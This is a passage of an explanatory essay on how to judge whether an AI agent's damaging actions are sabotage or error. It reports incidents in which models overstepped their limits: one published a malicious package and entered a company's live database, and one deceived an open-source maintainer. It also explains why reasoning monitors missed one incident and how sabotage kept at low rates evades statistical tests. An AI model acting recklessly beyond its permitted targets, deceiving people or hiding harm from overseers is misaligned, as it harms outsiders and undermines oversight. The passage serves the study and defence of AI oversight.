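Anthropic later applied several of these checks to the three incidents it had found among its past cybersecurity tests. It worries most about the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software. One of the systems that installed the package leaked login details, which the model then used to enter a security company's live database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

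In July, Anthropic accepted that explanation, but after a longer investigation it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its researchers showed tool results from the run one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions.

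The researchers also edited the evidence and reran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

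If the behaviour had been an honest mistake, it should have become much rarer as the evidence improved. If the model had been trying to harm outsiders, confirmation that they were real should not have stopped it. Anthropic describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, meaning that the model was willing to keep working on the task even if this could cause harm. The law also distinguishes recklessness from both carelessness and intent. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence.

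Some of this behaviour may have been the model carrying on with what it had already started. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

These experiments are limited because AI models simulated some of the tool results and graded most of the answers, and because Anthropic was investigating its own product. It has since given METR broad access for an independent investigation. But reruns can still show whether the behaviour in a single transcript is typical. In one seemingly reassuring case, another of Anthropic's models recognised a real company during its attack and stopped, but in reruns from the same point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

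The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in late July. Its technical paper, which Willison quotes, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 at nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model created a GitHub account and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attack. AISI could not determine how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. Even in this case, the model was trying to solve its challenge, so deceiving someone does not by itself show that the model aimed to cause harm.

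### How much can one sign prove?

Investigators have to weigh a sign of intent against how rare deliberate harm is. As an invented example, suppose one damaging change in 1,000 is deliberate, and a misleading summary accompanies 60% of the deliberate changes and 3% of the accidental ones. A misleading summary is then 20 times as likely when the change is deliberate.

Out of 100,000 damaging changes, 100 would be deliberate, and 60 of those would have a misleading summary. Of the 99,900 accidental changes, 2,997 would also have one. An investigator who finds a misleading summary should therefore put the probability of intent at 60/3,057, or about 2%.

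Further signs help if they are independent. The table assumes that each is as strong as the misleading summary:

| Share of damaging changes that are deliberate | One sign | Two signs | Three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 98% | 99.9% |

The signs often won't be independent. An agent with too little time may write a poor summary, make most of its mistakes in the hardest code, and do better when it hears about a review. That single innocent cause would explain all three signs, so 89% would be far too high. But an explicit plan to cause the outage could be thousands of times as likely under sabotage as under an accident, which would outweigh even a very low starting probability.

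*Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies a similar caution to public reports of AI misbehaviour by instructing its AI classifier to assume ordinary error whenever it is uncertain. It also notes that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models become more capable. If an agent reliably estimates database load in other tasks, its failure to do so on Monday deserves more suspicion than the same failure by an agent that never gets such estimates right.

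### Small harms in large numbers

An agent that did harm on purpose in small amounts might never make a change that seemed worth investigating. Its overall record could still look worse than normal. Suppose 2.0% of an agent's changes are normally defective, and sabotage raises this to 2.5%. Only an increase matters here, so the company can use a one-sided test. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the number of changes it must review is

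n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.020 and p₁ is 0.025. This gives about 5,200. The company would normally expect 104 defects among them, and 130 with sabotage, and it would raise an alarm at 121 or more. At five minutes per review, the test takes about 430 hours of work.

The formula assumes the company knows the normal rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a comparison group of equal size, it needs about 10,900 changes in each group. If the company ran an experiment in which it told the agent to expect a review for a random half of its tasks, it would need as many changes in each half to detect a difference between 2.0% and 2.5%. If reviewers notice only half of all defects, the original test needs about 10,600 changes instead of 5,200.

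Teams can reach such numbers by pooling their records. A team that reviews ten of its agent's changes a day needs 520 days to reach 5,200, but twenty such teams together need 26. In those 26 days, a single team would expect about five defects normally and six or seven with sabotage, so its own test would have only about a 12% chance of detecting the difference. The teams must agree on what counts as a defect, or the pooled rate will mean little.

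Pooling can also hide harm that affects only one team. If sabotage raises the rate in one of the twenty teams, the company-wide rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.025%, and the test would need about 1.9 million changes to detect the increase. The company should therefore also test each team separately, although twenty tests will typically produce about one false alarm.

**A changing baseline** can be just as misleading. If tasks get harder and the defect rate without sabotage rises to 2.3%, the test will raise a false alarm 47% of the time. If a better model lowers that rate to 1.6% and sabotage adds 0.5 percentage points, the test will detect the resulting 2.1% rate as a problem only about 14% of the time. Continuous monitoring may raise an alarm sooner than a fixed test, but it also needs a sound baseline. Because companies replace their models every few months, a fair comparison usually requires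 other agents or people doing similar work in the same weeks.

Even if the company proves that the defect rate has risen, a worse model, a vaguer instruction or planted text could have raised it by the same amount as sabotage. Suppose an ordinary decline of this size has a 10% chance of occurring in a given period and sabotage has a 0.1% chance. Sabotage is then 100 times less likely before the test, and it remains 100 times less likely afterwards because either would be expected to produce the same 130 defects. Reviewing another 50,000 changes would make the company more certain of the increase but would not help it identify the cause. To learn more, investigators have to look at what the defects have in common and what the changes do.

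### Stuxnet and the xz backdoor

The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, caused damage that at first looked like ordinary equipment faults. It may have destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, but the centrifuges were fragile and often broke anyway. A Belarusian security company found the worm in 2010 while investigating computers in Iran that kept restarting. Analysts later showed that it interfered only with equipment arranged like that at Natanz, and an accidental bug is unlikely to be so selective.

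In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund had reduced background activity on a test machine to measure database performance. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz, a widely used compression tool, and found a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the project's trust.

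The half-second delay that led Freund to investigate could easily have been a performance bug. He found the evidence of intent in the code. Malicious code can be long enough to reveal its purpose, but the agent only replaced 60 with 5, so an investigator of the shop's outage would have less evidence to work with.

### How likely do developers think sabotage is?

Anthropic's published estimates have become slightly less reassuring. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave almost the same rating in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and said it did not believe Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous coherent goals. METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026),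 considered the evidence about that model "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places.

In August, the rating rose to "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, citing its increased uncertainty about how its models behave.

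These ratings can't serve as the starting probability for the shop's outage because they concern catastrophes, and because the February definition of sabotage includes harm that a model does "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals". By the August edition, the company had renamed the category "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", which fits its contents better. Researchers disagree about the terms too. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that some count an AI as "scheming" even when someone instructed it to behave harmfully, while others require the behaviour to arise unprompted.

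The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that known misalignment should do little harm, and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The first claim matters most, because finding no sabotage is reassuring only if models would struggle to hide it. The report separately covers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model holds back effort across many tasks. Of the threats it covers, this one is most like the small harms in the defect-rate example.

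Outside scrutiny of the August assessment was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated experiments in which frontier models covertly changed code, or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These experiments show that models can do this, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

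Counts from real use and testing are large but hard to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most were not known to have caused harm outside those tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incident as severe as the four it already knew about. But it was looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a damaging change to an internal setting.

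### A main defence or a backstop?

A company might monitor for harm first and consider intent later. Monitoring outcomes can catch errors, bad instructions, manipulation and sabotage, and measures such as database load don't depend on the agent's own account. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitoring outcomes also lets agents work without waiting for a person to approve every change.

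The main objection is that detection comes after the harm. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25, but its security team didn't notice unusual data transfers until July 28. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. A statistical test is even slower. In the defect-rate example, the company would suffer an average of 26 extra defects before it had an 80% chance of noticing. The test also relies on counting a series of small harms, so it doesn't help if a single action can do unacceptable damage.

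Limited permissions and timely review can stop an action before it does damage, without anyone having to establish intent. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as planned. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents at several organisations was a lack of monitoring (*AI agents went rogue again*). The two views are compatible, since live monitoring of agents' actions, unlike a monthly count of defects, can also stop an attack in progress.

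Restrictions also have drawbacks. An agent that can't change live settings can't fix stale prices by itself, and one that can may still choose a harmful value. The better choice depends on how much harm can accumulate before the alarm. If each extra defect costs $200 to repair, 26 of them cost $5,200, probably less than 430 hours of reviews. For small, reversible harms, monitoring outcomes can reasonably be the main defence if the company can count defects easily, for example from rollbacks and customer complaints. If one defect could expose every customer's payment details, monitoring outcomes can only be a secondary defence.

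The shop could let agents choose any expiry time from 15 to 60 minutes and require a review for anything shorter. At 15 minutes, checkout would have kept working during the sale, and engineers could have used the load graph to decide whether even 15 minutes was too short.
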